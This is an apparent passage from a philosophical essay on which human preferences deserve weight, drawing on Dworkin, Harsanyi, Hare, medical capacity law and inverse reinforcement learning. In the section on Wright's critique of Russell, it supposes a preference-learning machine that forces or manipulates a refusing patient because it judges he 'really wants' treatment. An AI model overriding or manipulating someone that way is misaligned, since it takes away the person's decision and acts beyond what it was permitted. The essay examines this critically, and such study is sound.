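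The rule excludes certain reasons for a decision but allows the same decision to be made for other reasons. If pornography caused violent crime, Dworkin would let the government restrict it, because that justification doesn't depend on anyone's contempt for the people who read it. Likewise, the clinic could choose Ben if the treatment worked badly for people with Ana's condition.

Some external preferences are honest opinions about fairness, such as an onlooker's view that the youngest patient should always go first. Hart objected that someone who loses a vote on such a question has only been outnumbered, not treated as an inferior. That seems correct, but the clinic can consider the onlooker's opinion as an argument instead of counting it as a preference. Whether youth is a good reason to treat Ben first doesn't depend on how many people in the waiting room think it is.

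### Malice and envy

Harsanyi excluded a narrower set of preferences. In his essay in the collection edited by Sen and Williams, he left out those based on "sadism, envy, resentment, and malice", even when they survive full information and careful reasoning. He thought that people's moral obligations to each other rest on goodwill and sympathy, and goodwill towards one person can't oblige anybody to help him hurt someone else out of spite. The spiteful person still belongs to the moral community, but his hostile preferences have no claim to be considered. In the clinic example, the onlookers would lose their 2 points each, but if one of them fell ill, his wish for treatment would count in full.

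Harsanyi didn't claim to have a general theory. He mentioned that the German philosopher Leonard Nelson had distinguished legitimate from illegitimate interests without giving a clear criterion, and thought a satisfactory one would be a major step forward.

Harsanyi's rule depends on the motive behind a preference, whereas Dworkin's depends on what the preference is about, so they sometimes give different results. Suppose the onlookers bear Ana no ill will but believe, with regret, that her caste ought to be treated last. Harsanyi's list doesn't obviously cover them, but they believe that some people count for less, so Dworkin's argument applies.

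Envy is the most doubtful item on Harsanyi's list. In the same collection, the philosopher R. M. Hare thought that utilitarians had good reason to favour fairly equal distributions, partly because inequality breeds envy, hatred and malice, which make people miserable. A government that ignored envy would lose this argument for equality. It might try to keep the argument by counting the pain of envy while ignoring the wish that others had less. But by the same reasoning, the clinic would have to count the onlookers' distress at Ana's treatment. If that distress is 2 for each of them, Ben is ahead again by 8 to 6. Dworkin avoids this result by also excluding the pain or disgust that people feel because they disapprove of how others live. To be consistent, Harsanyi would probably have to exclude distress that comes only from malice or envy, and so give up Hare's argument.

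Sen and Williams give the example of Mr A, who doesn't want to read a certain book but wants even more strongly that Ms B shouldn't read it. As a compromise, the economist James Mirrlees suggested ignoring the effect on A if A "could just decide not to be unhappy" about her reading it. This is sensible for books, but someone with a deep-seated prejudice may be unable to decide that, and it would be odd to give his preference more weight for that reason.

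### Russell's proposal for machines

The computer scientist Stuart Russell took up Harsanyi's idea in *Human Compatible* (2019), a book about building machines that serve human preferences. He describes a person's overall happiness as depending partly on her own well-being and partly on other people's. In a simplified version, if Alice's well-being is a and Bob's is b, her overall happiness is

a + c × b

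where c measures how much she cares about him. If c is 0.5, an improvement of 4 in Bob's life makes her happier by 2. If c is −0.5, she gains 2 when his life gets worse by 4. Russell sides with Harsanyi about negative values of c. He thinks it reasonable for designers to put a cautious thumb on the scales here, so that a machine gives no weight to one person's pleasure in another's suffering.

He is less confident about envy and pride. Suppose Alice doesn't enjoy Bob's suffering but minds how far he is ahead of her. If e measures how much she minds, her happiness falls by e × (b − a), which makes it

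(1 + e) × a + (c − e) × b

So envy reduces the coefficient on b, just as malice does. If Alice's affection c is 0.3 and her envy e is 0.5, the coefficient is −0.2, so she is better off when Bob does worse, even though she is fond of him. Designers who set every negative total to zero would treat her as indifferent to Bob. Removing only the envy would keep her affection at 0.3. This seems fairer to her, but it requires knowing how much of each feeling she has.

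Envy and pride are also much more common than sadism. Many people work hard for a good school, a nice house or a promotion partly because others don't have one. A machine that ignored this motive would disregard much of what ordinary people want, including people who would never wish anyone harm.

### Parents and allies

If we reverse the two patients' preferences, Ben wants the treatment with a strength of 6 and Ana with 4. Ana's parents want her to have it with a strength of 3 each, and Ben has no family. If every preference counts, Ana gets the treatment by 10 to 6. Harsanyi's rule doesn't change this result, because loving one's daughter isn't antisocial. Dworkin would rightly reject it. He defends people's right not to lose out because others "care less" for them than for other people, and Ben would lose out for that reason.

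However, a mother's hopes for her child surely count sometimes. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), Derek Parfit imagined talking to a stranger on a train and coming to want very much that she should succeed. They never meet again. If she succeeds years later and he never hears of it, his life doesn't seem to have gone any better. One response is that only desires about a person's own life affect how well it goes. But Ana's mother differs from the traveller because bringing up Ana is a large part of her own life, and if Ana dies, she loses her daughter.

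Her wish is therefore partly personal and partly external, and nobody can say how much of the 3 belongs to each. Dworkin faced this problem with people who object to pornographic posters. They may want pleasant streets, disapprove of their neighbours, or dislike their own interest in the posters. He thought that even perfect information wouldn't separate these motives, because the words people use for motives aren't precise enough. His solution was that mixed preferences may justify small burdens, such as making a customer travel to another district, but not serious damage, such as banning what he reads. Under this rule, the parents' feelings couldn't justify denying Ben his treatment, but they could affect the clinic's visiting hours.

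Parfit's example also shows that a preference can be compatible with equal standing without being good for the person who holds it, since the traveller's wish threatens nobody's standing but fulfilling it does nothing for him. Conversely, the man who has made his rivals' suffering his life's cause may have a real stake in it, but the clinic should still ignore that preference because it is incompatible with his rivals' equal standing.

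Hart described another kind of benevolent preference. In 1967, Parliament decriminalised sex between men in private in England and Wales. Hart supposed that heterosexual liberals, who wanted this freedom for others and not for themselves, had made the difference, and he asked how the defeated side could complain of unequal treatment. Dworkin's rule would exclude the liberals' preferences, but in this case that would do no damage, because it would also exclude their opponents' preferences and leave only those of people who wanted the freedom for themselves.

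Ignoring allies does more damage when a minority wants something that costs everyone else money. Suppose five wheelchair users each want ramps with a strength of 10, and a thousand taxpayers would each lose 0.1. Among the taxpayers, 300 also want the ramps for the wheelchair users' sake, at 0.5 each. If all these preferences count, the ramps win by 200 to 100. If the 300 taxpayers' external preferences are excluded, the ramps lose by 100 to 50. Harsanyi's rule, which counts them, gives the better answer here. Dworkin could reply that wheelchair users are entitled to get into public buildings and shouldn't need to win a vote, but then the right settles the question and the sum hardly matters.

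### Hare's fanatic

Hare would not exclude any of these preferences. On his method, someone making a moral judgement imagines being in the position of each person affected, with that person's desires, and gives equal weight to equally strong desires. The judge's own ideals count too, but only as one person's among the rest. Hare accepts that if a Nazi's desire to be rid of Jews were strong enough to outweigh all the suffering that satisfying it would cause, it ought to be satisfied. He replies that no actual Nazi had desires that strong. He also thinks our intuitions against this conclusion are no objection to it, because they developed for ordinary cases and this one is fantastic.

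This is a fair reply about a single fanatic. If the victims' suffering comes to 1,000, one person's hatred is unlikely to match it. But a large crowd can outweigh that suffering without any fanatics. If 10,001 people each have a mild dislike of strength 0.1, their dislike adds up to 1,000.1. A large majority that mildly dislikes a minority is a realistic case.

Hare's better defence is that people shouldn't decide such cases by adding up desires on the spot. In his reply to the philosopher J. L. Mackie, published in *Utility and Rights* (Frey, 1984), he distinguishes two levels of moral thinking. At the critical level, an impartial thinker asks which simple principles would serve everyone's interests best if people generally accepted them. Those principles will include rights. At the other level, that of daily life, people should follow the principles even when respecting a right harms others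 more than it benefits its holder. So the clinic could have a firm rule against considering what onlookers think of a patient's group.

That would protect Ana, but only if the rule serves people's interests best overall. Dworkin complains that such arguments justify people's convictions by contingent facts that people don't base them on. Most people who think the clinic should ignore the onlookers wouldn't change their minds on learning that there were more of them.

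Hare's example of a right shows that excluding external and malicious preferences isn't always enough to protect someone. Tom is consumed with desire for Ann, who has only a slight preference for refusing him. If his desire has a strength of 9 and her preference a strength of 1, the sum favours him. Harsanyi's rule and Dworkin's would both count his desire, because he bears her no malice and his desire is arguably about what he himself gets. Ann is protected because the decision is hers, however strong anybody's wishes are. Sen and Williams reach a similar view of Mr A and the book. Mr A may have a right to decide what he reads, but not what someone else reads, so the stronger of his two wishes need not be the more important one.

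### The deferential wife

In *Servility and Self-Respect* (1973), the philosopher Thomas Hill described a wife who is devoted to serving her husband. She wears the clothes he likes, entertains his guests and moves to another city for his job. She rarely forms interests of her own, and when she does, she counts them as less important than his. She agrees that women are as capable as men, but believes that a wife's proper role is to serve her family. She is happy, and proud of doing it well.

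Her preference resembles that of Sarah's admirers, except that she herself loses by it. Dworkin's right to equal treatment, as he words it, doesn't cover her case, because it protects people from what others think they should have. But his argument from contradiction still applies, since she too denies that everyone's preferences count equally.

Suppose a deferential wife wants to stay near her friends, with a strength of 5, and her husband wants to move, with a strength of 3. She also wants his wishes to come before hers, with a strength of 4. If we count all three preferences, they move, by 7 to 5. If we exclude her preference for putting his wishes first, they stay, by 5 to 3. A family counsellor might be right to point this out to her. But the wife in Hill's example may have no wish of her own about where to live. In that case they move even if we exclude her deference, because his preference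 is the only one left. Applying the test can stop her from discounting her own interests, but it can't give her interests she never formed. If her upbringing prevented her from forming them, the tests for adaptive preferences are more likely to identify what went wrong.

Giving way to a husband isn't always servile. Hill thought the deferential wife's fault was that she didn't properly understand or value her own rights. Another woman might know that she has an equal say and choose to move because the job matters so much to her husband. Her choice is a gift to him, and refusing to count it would be insulting. The counsellor could accept that decision from either woman, since treating people as equals normally includes letting them decide where to live. But the counsellor shouldn't treat the deferential wife's wishes as worth less from then on.

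### The same standard for everybody

A test of content removes only one of the five preferences this inquiry began with. The woman with anorexia and the man who fears poison don't deny anyone equal standing by refusing food or medicine. The gambler and the woman who wants no schooling also pass, unless she wants none because she thinks girls matter less. The test does exclude some preferences that come from illness. A depressed patient may want less pain relief than others get because she believes she is worthless, which is a belief about who counts. But the woman with anorexia wants to be thin, and she needn't think she matters less than anyone else to want that.

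A test of procedure seems more promising for her. It requires a doctor who wants to overrule her to accept the same standard for people without a diagnosis. He might propose that nobody may pursue a goal that carries more than a 10 percent risk of death within the year. This would allow him to feed her, but it would also end political hunger strikes and stop some mountaineers from climbing. If he raises the limit to spare the mountaineers, some patients with anorexia will fall below it too. If he exempts climbing because he thinks it is worth the risk, he is judging what people should value.

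This is useful because people are more careful with rules that might apply to them, but it is also demanding. English capacity law would fail a strict version, since it lets others overrule people only if they have an impairment of mind or brain.

But applying a rule to everyone doesn't make it a good rule. Hare himself points out that a principle permitting everybody to commit rape is as universal in form as one forbidding it. A universal rule can also mention a diagnosis. For Hare, a person's situation includes his psychology, so a doctor can consistently hold that others should feed anyone who has anorexia, including the doctor himself if he ever develops it. To forbid such a rule, one has to add, and separately defend, the claim that a diagnosis is not a relevant difference between people.

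A rule can also target a group without mentioning it. Dworkin imagines that all exciting literature causes some crime, and that officials ban pornography but spare Shakespeare because they think his plays are valuable enough to justify the harm. He thinks this could be a legitimate judgement about books, but it could also hide the view that people who enjoy pornography are worse people. If the danger of such hidden prejudice were great enough, he would let a society forbid officials to make these judgements. A hospital rule against "unreasonable concern with weight" would raise the same suspicion.

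Hare's procedure requires more than universality, since he chooses between rules by imagining what everyone affected would want. But he first corrects those wants for ignorance and confusion, so his procedure gives the same results here as the informed-preference tests. It helps the man who fears poison but not the woman with anorexia, and impartiality between people doesn't change the result in either case.

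T. M. Scanlon's essay in Nino's collection suggests a different kind of equality. Scanlon thinks many rights exist to give people an acceptable share of control over important parts of their lives. People disagree about what is good and want to act on their own views, and they also care who makes a decision, apart from whether it is correct. On this approach, everyone could have the same authority to refuse what others want to put into their bodies. The woman with anorexia and the man who fears poison would both have it, although his refusal would be based on a mistake and would kill him.

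Scanlon doesn't treat such rights as absolute. In his example, a village limits each household to one bucket of water a day during a drought, but there is no point in keeping to the limit when the pump-house is on fire. He also distinguishes the value of having a right from the harm done by violating it on a particular occasion, as when a policeman searches somebody who happens not to mind. One could therefore argue that overriding the deluded man does him little harm, because his refusal doesn't get him what he wants. But this argument doesn't work for the woman with anorexia, because her refusal does get her what she wants.

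## The immanentist objection: no neutral standpoint for sorting preferences

Whoever applies these tests has values too. A doctor who attributes a patient's love of thinness to her illness, and discounts it as pathological, is relying partly on a view about how much thinness ought to matter. A critic could argue that all sorting works this way, so one person's values always end up overruling another's. On this view, people do all their valuing from within their own lives, and nobody can step outside to check whose values are right. The phrase "immanentist objection" describes this argument ("immanent" means "within"), but it doesn't seem to be an established name in philosophy.

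### The argument

1. Anyone who sorts preferences into proper and improper ones needs a standard.
2. Facts alone don't supply a standard. They show how people differ, but not which differences are faults.
3. So the standard has to come from somebody's values.
4. There is no standpoint outside people's values from which to show that one person's are correct and another's mistaken.
5. It is prejudice to count a person's preferences for less because of values she doesn't share and that nobody can justify to her on neutral ground.
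6. Therefore nobody can sort other people's preferences without prejudice.

The values used to judge a person's preference are sometimes that person's own, but the argument's conclusion assumes they always come from someone else. The man who fears poison wants to stay alive, so a designer who corrects his mistake can judge his refusal by the man's own values. The argument is much stronger for the woman with anorexia, whose own values support what she wants.

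Critics draw conclusions of different strengths from this objection. The strongest is that no set of proper preferences exists, so the tests have nothing to identify. More cautious critics accept that such a set may exist, but think nobody can identify it without prejudice. The weakest conclusion is that even someone who had identified the set would not be entitled to impose it. Mill's rule against compelling people for their own good requires only this last conclusion.

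The boldest claim, that no preference is improper, protects people less than one might expect. It implies that a doctor's preference for force-feeding patients isn't improper either, and that "prejudice" is only a name for values the critic dislikes. To protect the woman with anorexia from her doctor, the critic needs at least one value that the doctor has to respect.

### Canguilhem on who decides what is an illness

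The best-known argument that facts don't supply the standard comes from the French philosopher of medicine Canguilhem, whose *The Normal and the Pathological* (2000) began as his 1943 doctoral thesis. He wrote that scientists can describe structures and behaviour objectively but can't call them pathological by "some purely objective criterion" (quoted in Veit, 2023, *Two Kinds of Biological Normativity*).

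Canguilhem's main target was the nineteenth-century view that disease is just more or less of something normal. The physiologist Claude Bernard had shown that healthy blood always contains sugar, and that sugar passes into the urine only when its level in the blood exceeds a threshold. Diabetes therefore looked like a matter of degree, which anyone could measure. Canguilhem thought this left out what makes it a disease, because measuring the sugar doesn't establish that the amount is bad. Similarly, a rise in the white blood cell count doesn't by itself indicate disease, since the count rises after a meal as well as at the start of an infection. On his account, medicine exists because people dread certain states and struggle against them, so the sick person calls a state pathological before any scientist does.

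This seems right about where medicine gets its purpose. But Canguilhem held that healthy and pathological norms of life really differ. As Veit explains, he took from the neurologist Kurt Goldstein the idea that a sick organism can get by only in a narrower range of conditions. Someone with a weak heart may feel well as long as she never climbs stairs. What she can no longer cope with might settle whether she is ill, but comparing her with the average person wouldn't.

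Canguilhem's account gives two answers about the woman with anorexia. If her own verdict decides, her thinness isn't pathological, because she prizes it. But Veit points out that for Canguilhem the judgement needn't be conscious, since even simple organisms respond to some conditions as bad for them. On that reading her thinness is pathological, because her body is struggling against starvation and can cope with less and less. Canguilhem did say that disease in human beings has to be recognised at the level of the whole conscious person, which favours her verdict. But her body is also part of the whole person.

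Boorse, who defined disorder by biological function, would reject the second premise. Veit accepts both Boorse's kind of norm and Canguilhem's, and doesn't think either reduces to the other. Even if Veit is right, the critic can still argue from the narrower premise that a failed mechanism alone doesn't justify discounting what somebody wants, as the example of the colour-blind man's taste in jumpers showed.

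### Deleuze and judging from outside

In a 1989 essay on Michel Foucault, the philosopher Gilles Deleuze contrasted "immanent evaluation" with "transcendent judgement". Jun explains in *Deleuze and Normativity* that a transcendent standard stands outside every way of living and applies to all of them, as Kant's moral law and Bentham's greatest happiness principle do. Deleuze thought that a unique mixture of forces produces each person, so people can only discover what is valuable in their lives by experiment. He also thought that oppressive institutions always assume that some people's values weigh more than others', and that universal rules hide how arbitrary this assumption is.

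Todd May, a philosopher who writes about Deleuze, drew from this the principle that people should, as far as possible, avoid telling others who they are or what they want. Preference learning comes close to doing that. A recommender system builds a model of what its user wants and shows the user items chosen using that model, sometimes under a heading like "Picked for you".

Jun objects that May's principle is itself a universal rule of the kind Deleuze rejected, and that it would forbid majority representation even in a bowling league. May also proposed that alternative practices should be free to flourish, other things being equal, but Jun replies that this doesn't obviously rule out killing for thrills. So a critic who relied only on this second principle would have trouble objecting to the man who wants his rivals to go without treatment.

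Jun's reading of Deleuze requires only that every norm stay open to criticism and change, and that no norm stop people from criticising others. He admits that this leaves a lot undecided. A society with a norm of vegetarianism could meet the requirement if people could still question the norm, but so could a society that ate meat, and the requirement gives no reason to prefer either. A hospital that fed patients with anorexia against their will could also meet it, if the hospital listened to former patients and was prepared to change its policy. The requirement gives people something like a right of appeal, which is valuable, but it doesn't forbid sorting preferences.

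### The "real" self

In his 1958 lecture *Two Concepts of Liberty*, the political philosopher Isaiah Berlin worried more about what people do once they claim to know others' proper interests than about whether such interests exist. In the abuse he described, someone divides a person into a higher, rational self and a lower, impulsive one, calls the higher self "real", and then identifies it with something larger, such as a nation, a church or a class. Its leaders can then force people to do things and insist that those people are free, because their real selves want to do them.

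Berlin accepted that it can sometimes be right to coerce people for their own good, but he objected to the further claim that this isn't coercion. A doctor who admits that he is forcing food on a patient to save her life has to defend doing so, but if he says that the real patient wants the food, he seems to have nothing to defend. Some people with anorexia also distinguish their real selves from their illness, but they are describing themselves, and nobody is using the description to overrule them.

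Wright (2023), in *Humanity Compatible*, applies a similar worry to AI. Stuart Russell wants machines to learn people's objectives from what they say and do, while remaining uncertain about them. Wright imagines a patient who refuses a treatment because he fears the pain, although he knows it would be good for him overall. A machine that tries to satisfy his preferences over his whole future life might decide that he "really wants" the treatment, and force or manipulate him to accept it. If he had strong preferences against manipulation, the machine would at best treat him like a child who won't take her medicine.

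Wright acknowledges that a machine of Russell's kind has an incentive to ask before acting, and that the incentive grows with its uncertainty. But the protection therefore weakens as the machine becomes more confident. Suppose that wrongly overriding the patient would mean a loss of 100 units, and asking him a loss of 2. If his answer would settle the matter, the machine should ask whenever its chance of being wrong is above 2 percent. Below that, it should go ahead without asking. A machine that had watched him for years might well become that confident, whether or not that confidence was justified.

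Wright would have the machine treat people as autonomous in Kant's sense. It could assume that the patient wills his own happiness and needs the treatment to achieve it, but not that he "really" willed the treatment. It would first respect his refusal, then help him with his fear. This isn't neutral either, since many people would dispute Kant's account of what people are. But it usefully lets the machine believe the treatment is in the patient's interest without treating that belief as his consent.

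### Running away as a disease

In 1851 Samuel Cartwright, a physician in Louisiana, claimed that enslaved people who ran away had a disease, which he named drapetomania, and so treated their wish to be free as a symptom. He thought owners could prevent almost all cases by keeping people submissive, and he recommended whipping those who became sulky "without cause".

Cartwright's theory shows a weakness in one safeguard on clinical tests. Harcarik and colleagues require a dysfunction so that doctors can't overrule people merely for having unusual values, but Cartwright claimed that runaways had one. A runaway would have easily passed the rest of their test, since he knew what he valued, reasoned about how to get it and acted on his conclusion.

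The American Psychiatric Association listed homosexuality as a mental disorder in its first diagnostic manual, in 1952, and did not vote to remove it until December 1973. Psychiatrists tried to cure gay men of their desires, in some cases with electric shocks. Many of them wanted to help, and some of their patients had asked for treatment after a lifetime of hearing that they were sick.

These terrible mistakes followed the prejudices of the time. Many of Cartwright's readers owned the people whose wishes he was explaining away. The mistakes support a high burden of proof for anyone who wants to call a desire a symptom, especially if the desire is inconvenient to the person making the diagnosis. They don't show that all sorting is prejudiced, since doctors in the same period also recognised delusions in people who really had them.

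### Will and preferences

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities, adopted in 2006, recognises that people with disabilities have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. In its 2014 interpretation of the article, General Comment No. 1, the committee that monitors the convention rejected tests of decision-making ability as grounds for taking away somebody's legal right to decide. It objected that authorities apply these tests in a discriminatory way to people with disabilities, and that using them presumes an assessor can accurately judge the inner workings of another person's mind.

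The committee wants states to support people in making their own decisions, for instance by helping them understand information or communicate a choice, and to stop appointing others to decide for them. When significant efforts fail to establish what a person wants, it says others should act on the "best interpretation" of her will and preferences instead of on her best interests. Suppose a woman who always hated hospitals can no longer communicate. Someone deciding what is best for her might keep her in hospital because it is safest, while someone interpreting her will might take her home.

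Several governments read the convention differently. When Australia ratified it in 2008, it declared that the convention allows people to make decisions for others as a last resort and with safeguards. Canada ratified it in 2010 and reserved the right to continue similar arrangements. Many clinicians have also objected to the committee's interpretation. In *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015, Melvyn Freeman and colleagues argued that this interpretation threatened other rights of people with mental disabilities, including the rights to health, liberty and life. If doctors may not treat the man who fears poison unless he agrees, he keeps his legal capacity but may die of a curable illness.

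A law could resolve the complaint about discrimination by applying the same test to everyone, with or without a diagnosis, as the psychiatrist George Szmukler and others have proposed. But it wouldn't resolve the committee's other complaint, because somebody would still have to assess what was going on in a patient's mind.

The committee's own standard also involves some sorting, because a person's will and her preferences can conflict. In 2019 Szmukler suggested treating "will" as a person's deeply held and fairly stable values, and "preferences" as her current inclinations. On that reading, the man who fears poison may want to refuse the pill although his will is to live, and his will should normally come first. This is close to the informed-preference tests, but it still improves on a doctor's opinion about what is good for him, because evidence about the man himself can show that an interpretation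 of his will is wrong. It would help less with a woman whose anorexia began in childhood, because the wish to be thin may be among her most stable values.

### Counting every desire

Critics who refuse to sort preferences still have to explain how people can want things that are bad for them. In *The Problem of Defective Desires*, Heathwood (2005) offers an explanation that doesn't disqualify any desire. He defends a simple theory of well-being on which every fulfilled desire is good for a person and every frustrated one is bad, in proportion to the desire's strength. The theory counts only basic desires, those for something for its own sake, and only while the person still has them. A person's level of well-being is the sum of the results over their whole life.

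In one of his examples, a thirsty man wants to drink from a river that he doesn't know is polluted. Say the desire has a strength of 5, and the illness would frustrate other desires with a total strength of 40. He gets 5 − 40 = −35 if he drinks and −5 if he doesn't. Quenching his thirst is good in itself but bad for him overall because it frustrates his other desires, and we can conclude this without judging the thirst improper.

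Heathwood treats desires that come from advertising in the same way. A person who buys a gadget after watching late-night television may not want it once it arrives, in which case owning it does him no good. He may also be unable to afford it. But if he can afford it and is still glad to have it, Heathwood thinks it benefits him, however the advertisers produced the desire. He also thinks calling a desire "inauthentic" can only mean that it conflicts with many of the person's other desires. So the gambler's betting is bad for him if it keeps him from getting things he wants more, and not otherwise.

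The same theory applies to the woman with anorexia. Suppose her desire to be thin has a strength of 50, and that if she lives, her other desires will bring her 30 a month. Without treatment, she stays thin for six months, too ill to enjoy anything else, and then dies with a total of 300. With treatment, she loses 50 and gains 30 each month while the desire lasts. If it fades after a year, she is at −240 and then gains 30 a month. She reaches 300 after another 18 months, so treatment is better for her if she lives longer than that. But if the desire never fades, she loses 20 a month for the rest of her life, and treatment is worse for her than dying untreated.

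This calculation can be made without judging that thinness is a bad thing to want, but it needs a forecast of what she will want for decades, including desires that the treatment itself may create or remove. A prejudiced forecaster could do a lot of harm, and even an accurate forecast could give disturbing results. In 1955, a gay man might have had more of his desires fulfilled if he could have come to want a conventional marriage, simply because other people were so determined to frustrate the desires he had.

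Deprivation causes a similar problem. Heathwood compares a man who loves background music and mashed potatoes with a twin who loves Mozart and fine food. The twin may be better off because he doesn't get bored and his desires are more intense. But Heathwood adds that somebody who will never be able to afford concerts and fancy dinners is probably better off keeping his plain tastes. That may be good advice to an individual, but it also implies that low expectations are good for the woman who wants no schooling, as long as nobody builds a school.

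The theory is only about how well off a person is, so some of its least attractive results matter less than they seem to. Heathwood accepts that a terrorist who loves making children suffer is doing well if he succeeds. Heathwood thinks the terrorist's well-being is part of what makes the case so infuriating, and that it gives nobody else a reason to help him. Someone who accepts the theory could therefore still exclude the preferences that Dworkin and Harsanyi wanted to exclude.

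Heathwood himself suspected in 2005 that the simple theory was false, because it counts desires about remote events, such as the success of a stranger one met on a train. In 2019 he still refused to idealise desires or to exclude non-autonomous ones, but he now counted only those in which a person is genuinely attracted to something. In one of his examples, a smoker who wants to quit spends a miserable month resisting cigarettes. At every moment he does what he most wants in the behavioural sense, yet the month is bad for him. He would have been better off smoking if he then died of an unrelated aneurysm.

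Heathwood now excludes some desires based on how a person wants something, regardless of whether it is worth wanting. An opponent of sorting could probably accept that. This exclusion might still change the result for some people with anorexia, because a patient who is only terrified of food may not be attracted to thinness at all.

### Whether refusing to sort is neutral

A doctor can often leave a patient alone, but the designer of a recommender system has to put something at the top of the list. Even if she counts every choice equally, she favours some preferences over others. Suppose the gambler picks up his phone ten times in an evening, nine times to bet and once to look up how to close his account. Equal counting gives betting a nine-to-one majority. But a craving comes back many times a night, while a decision to quit may need only one search, so equal counting favours cravings. The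 designer could give the search more weight, but she would then be sorting the gambler's preferences herself.

Taking people at their word can also serve the powerful. Defenders of slavery called running away a disease, but they also cited enslaved people's professed contentment as evidence that slavery suited them. Enslaved people could be whipped for saying otherwise, yet anyone who accepted every stated preference would have had to accept that evidence.

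This is a good reply to the claim that sorting preferences is uniquely prejudiced, since the critic has no value-free alternative. But it doesn't show that anyone sorts preferences accurately, and it does little to answer the claim that nobody is entitled to impose the result. For example, a doctor may rely on many values in deciding not to force-feed a patient, but that decision still leaves the patient to choose whether to eat.

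### How people exposed the bad diagnoses

People can criticise values without an impossible outside standpoint, as some did when they showed at the time that Cartwright was wrong. In 1856 the journalist and landscape architect Frederick Law Olmsted pointed out that white indentured servants had often run away too, and joked that the disease must have come from Europe. The joke works because it applies Cartwright's standard to people Cartwright would never have called ill.

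In 1957 the psychologist Evelyn Hooker published a study that gave standard personality tests to 30 gay men and 30 straight men, none of them in therapy. Experts who read the results without knowing which men were gay could not tell the groups apart. Psychiatrists had formed their views of gay men largely from patients, who were likely to be troubled whatever their sexuality.

Olmsted relied on consistency and Hooker on evidence, and their opponents claimed to care about both, so neither critic needed a standpoint outside all human valuing. This is the best reply to the claim that nobody can detect prejudice in sorting preferences. It also counts against the idea that there is nothing to get wrong, although someone who held that view could call Cartwright inconsistent without saying that the wish to be free was proper.

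The critic can fairly answer that criticism is slow. Psychiatrists went on treating gay men during the sixteen years between Hooker's study and the association's vote. Also, in both cases criticism removed a bad reason for discounting preferences. That gives people grounds to trust it to expose bad tests, but weaker grounds to think it can produce good ones.

### Real interests

Gilabert, in *Real Interests, Well-Being, and Ideology Critique*, contradicts the boldest form of the objection by arguing that some things are good for people whether or not they want them. His main example is work. Employees may put up with repetitive jobs and domineering bosses because they believe that anybody who works hard will prosper, or that they should look for fulfilment outside work. Gilabert thinks such jobs still frustrate their real interests in self-determination and in developing their abilities.

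One of his arguments is about how people explain changes in what they want. Suppose the woman who wants no schooling goes to school and comes to value it. She might then say that school would have been good for her years earlier, when she did not want to go. Her claim is hard to make sense of if things are good for her only because she wants them. The critic could reply that she is now judging her earlier life by her later values, and that before she went to school she would have judged those later values just as confidently.

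To work out which things are good in this way, Gilabert uses a test proposed by the philosopher Brad Hooker. Someone applying the test imagines two lives that are as similar as possible, except that the first contains more of something, such as knowledge. If the first life seems better for the person living it, they check whether anything else, such as extra pleasure, could explain the difference. Gilabert admits that people's judgements about such cases may reflect the prejudices of their society, so he recommends that people with different experiences compare their judgements with general principles and findings from social science, and revise whichever seem least defensible. He treats every result as provisional, and his ideal is a result that everyone affected would accept on reflection.

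He is less persuasive against someone who denies that real interests exist. He doesn't offer a general defence of his view of well-being, and much of his case is that it explains the difference between real and apparent interests better than its rivals do. A critic who rejects that difference doesn't need it explained. His method is a more useful answer to the claim that nobody can identify proper interests fairly, because it gives the people whose interests are in question a say in the result. But getting everyone to agree about anorexia would take an extraordinary amount of discussion.

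Gilabert also takes the danger of imposing seriously. He thinks moral reasons limit what people may do for anyone's good. Self-determination is one of the real interests on his list, so overruling a worker for her own good damages one of the interests it is supposed to protect. He also warns against treating people as dupes. A worker who avoids union meetings may understand her interests very well and stay away because organisers tend to get fired.

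### The person's own standards

The gap in the original argument suggests another reply, which is to judge a person's preferences only by her own standards. Franklin and colleagues argue that even the definition of a person's best interests depends on her meta-preferences. For example, a designer might require corrected preferences to be consistent, but the wish to be consistent is itself a preference, and it is stronger in some people than in others. Franklin and colleagues also cite research in which emotional decisions were more consistent than unemotional ones, so a designer who filtered out emotion to make someone's preferences more consistent might make them less so.

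Even a follower of Deleuze could accept some tests of this kind. Jun describes an old anarchist rule that political methods should match the aims they serve. The rule needs no moral law behind it, because it only tells people how to achieve their existing aims. Telling the man who fears poison that his pill is harmless, or a gambler who hates his habit that he could block the app, works the same way. In these cases the sorting uses no outsider's values, so the charge of prejudice fails. But a learning system would first have to find out what the person's standards are, and different sets of goals can produce exactly the same choices.

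The test does worse when a person's standards are part of the problem. A gay man who asked a psychiatrist to cure him in 1960 judged his desires improper by his own standards, which came from people who despised him. Anyone who says he should have changed his standards and kept his desires has to appeal to something beyond what he then believed. One could predict that he would have changed his mind in a kinder society, but that means choosing the society, and the critic would ask who gets to choose it. The woman with anorexia has the opposite problem, since her desire meets her own standards and the test gives no reason to question it.

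Wright's frightened patient knows that he needs the treatment and would say so if asked, so his own standards clearly recommend it. A machine could therefore identify his interest without prejudice. But he is still refusing, and being right about his interest doesn't entitle the machine to deceive him or hold him down. It could remind him of what he is trying to achieve and ask whether he would like something for the pain.

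## Why observed behaviour does not identify a person's proper interests

Most learning systems have only a record of what people did, without any statement of what they were trying to achieve, so designers have to infer what people want from their behaviour. Computer scientists call this inverse reinforcement learning, because ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward function and looks for behaviour that scores well on it. But people's behaviour depends both on what they want and on how well they pursue it. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of observation can separate the two without an assumption about one of them.

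### One habit, three explanations

Armstrong and Mindermann model a person as a reward function and a planner. The reward function R gives a number to each action in each situation. The planner p turns R into behaviour, and includes all the person's biases and mistakes. The person's policy π is everything they would do in every situation they could face. A planner and reward function together explain the person's behaviour if p(R) = π.

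Suppose a system has watched a man bet £10 every night and knows nothing else about him. A winning bet pays £30, including the stake, and the true chance of winning is 0.3. On average he loses £1 a night, since 0.3 × 30 − 10 = −1. At least three combinations of what he wants and how he makes decisions could explain his betting.

1. He values a night's betting at 5 and a night without it at 0, and he always chooses the option he values more.
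2. He values a night's betting at −5 and a night without it at 0, and he always chooses the option he values less.
3. He cares only about money, but he thinks his chance of winning is 0.4. He therefore expects to gain £2 a night, since 0.4 × 30 − 10 = 2.

Each pair predicts a bet every night, so another thousand nights of betting would not show which pair is correct. But a friend would leave the first man alone, help the second close his account and show the third the real odds.

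The friend could also show the man the odds and see what he does. If he stops betting, the first two explanations no longer fit, but both are easy to repair. One fits again if he values betting at 5 before he knows the odds and at −5 afterwards. The perverse explanation fits again if those two values are reversed. These repairs look contrived, but they fit everything he did.

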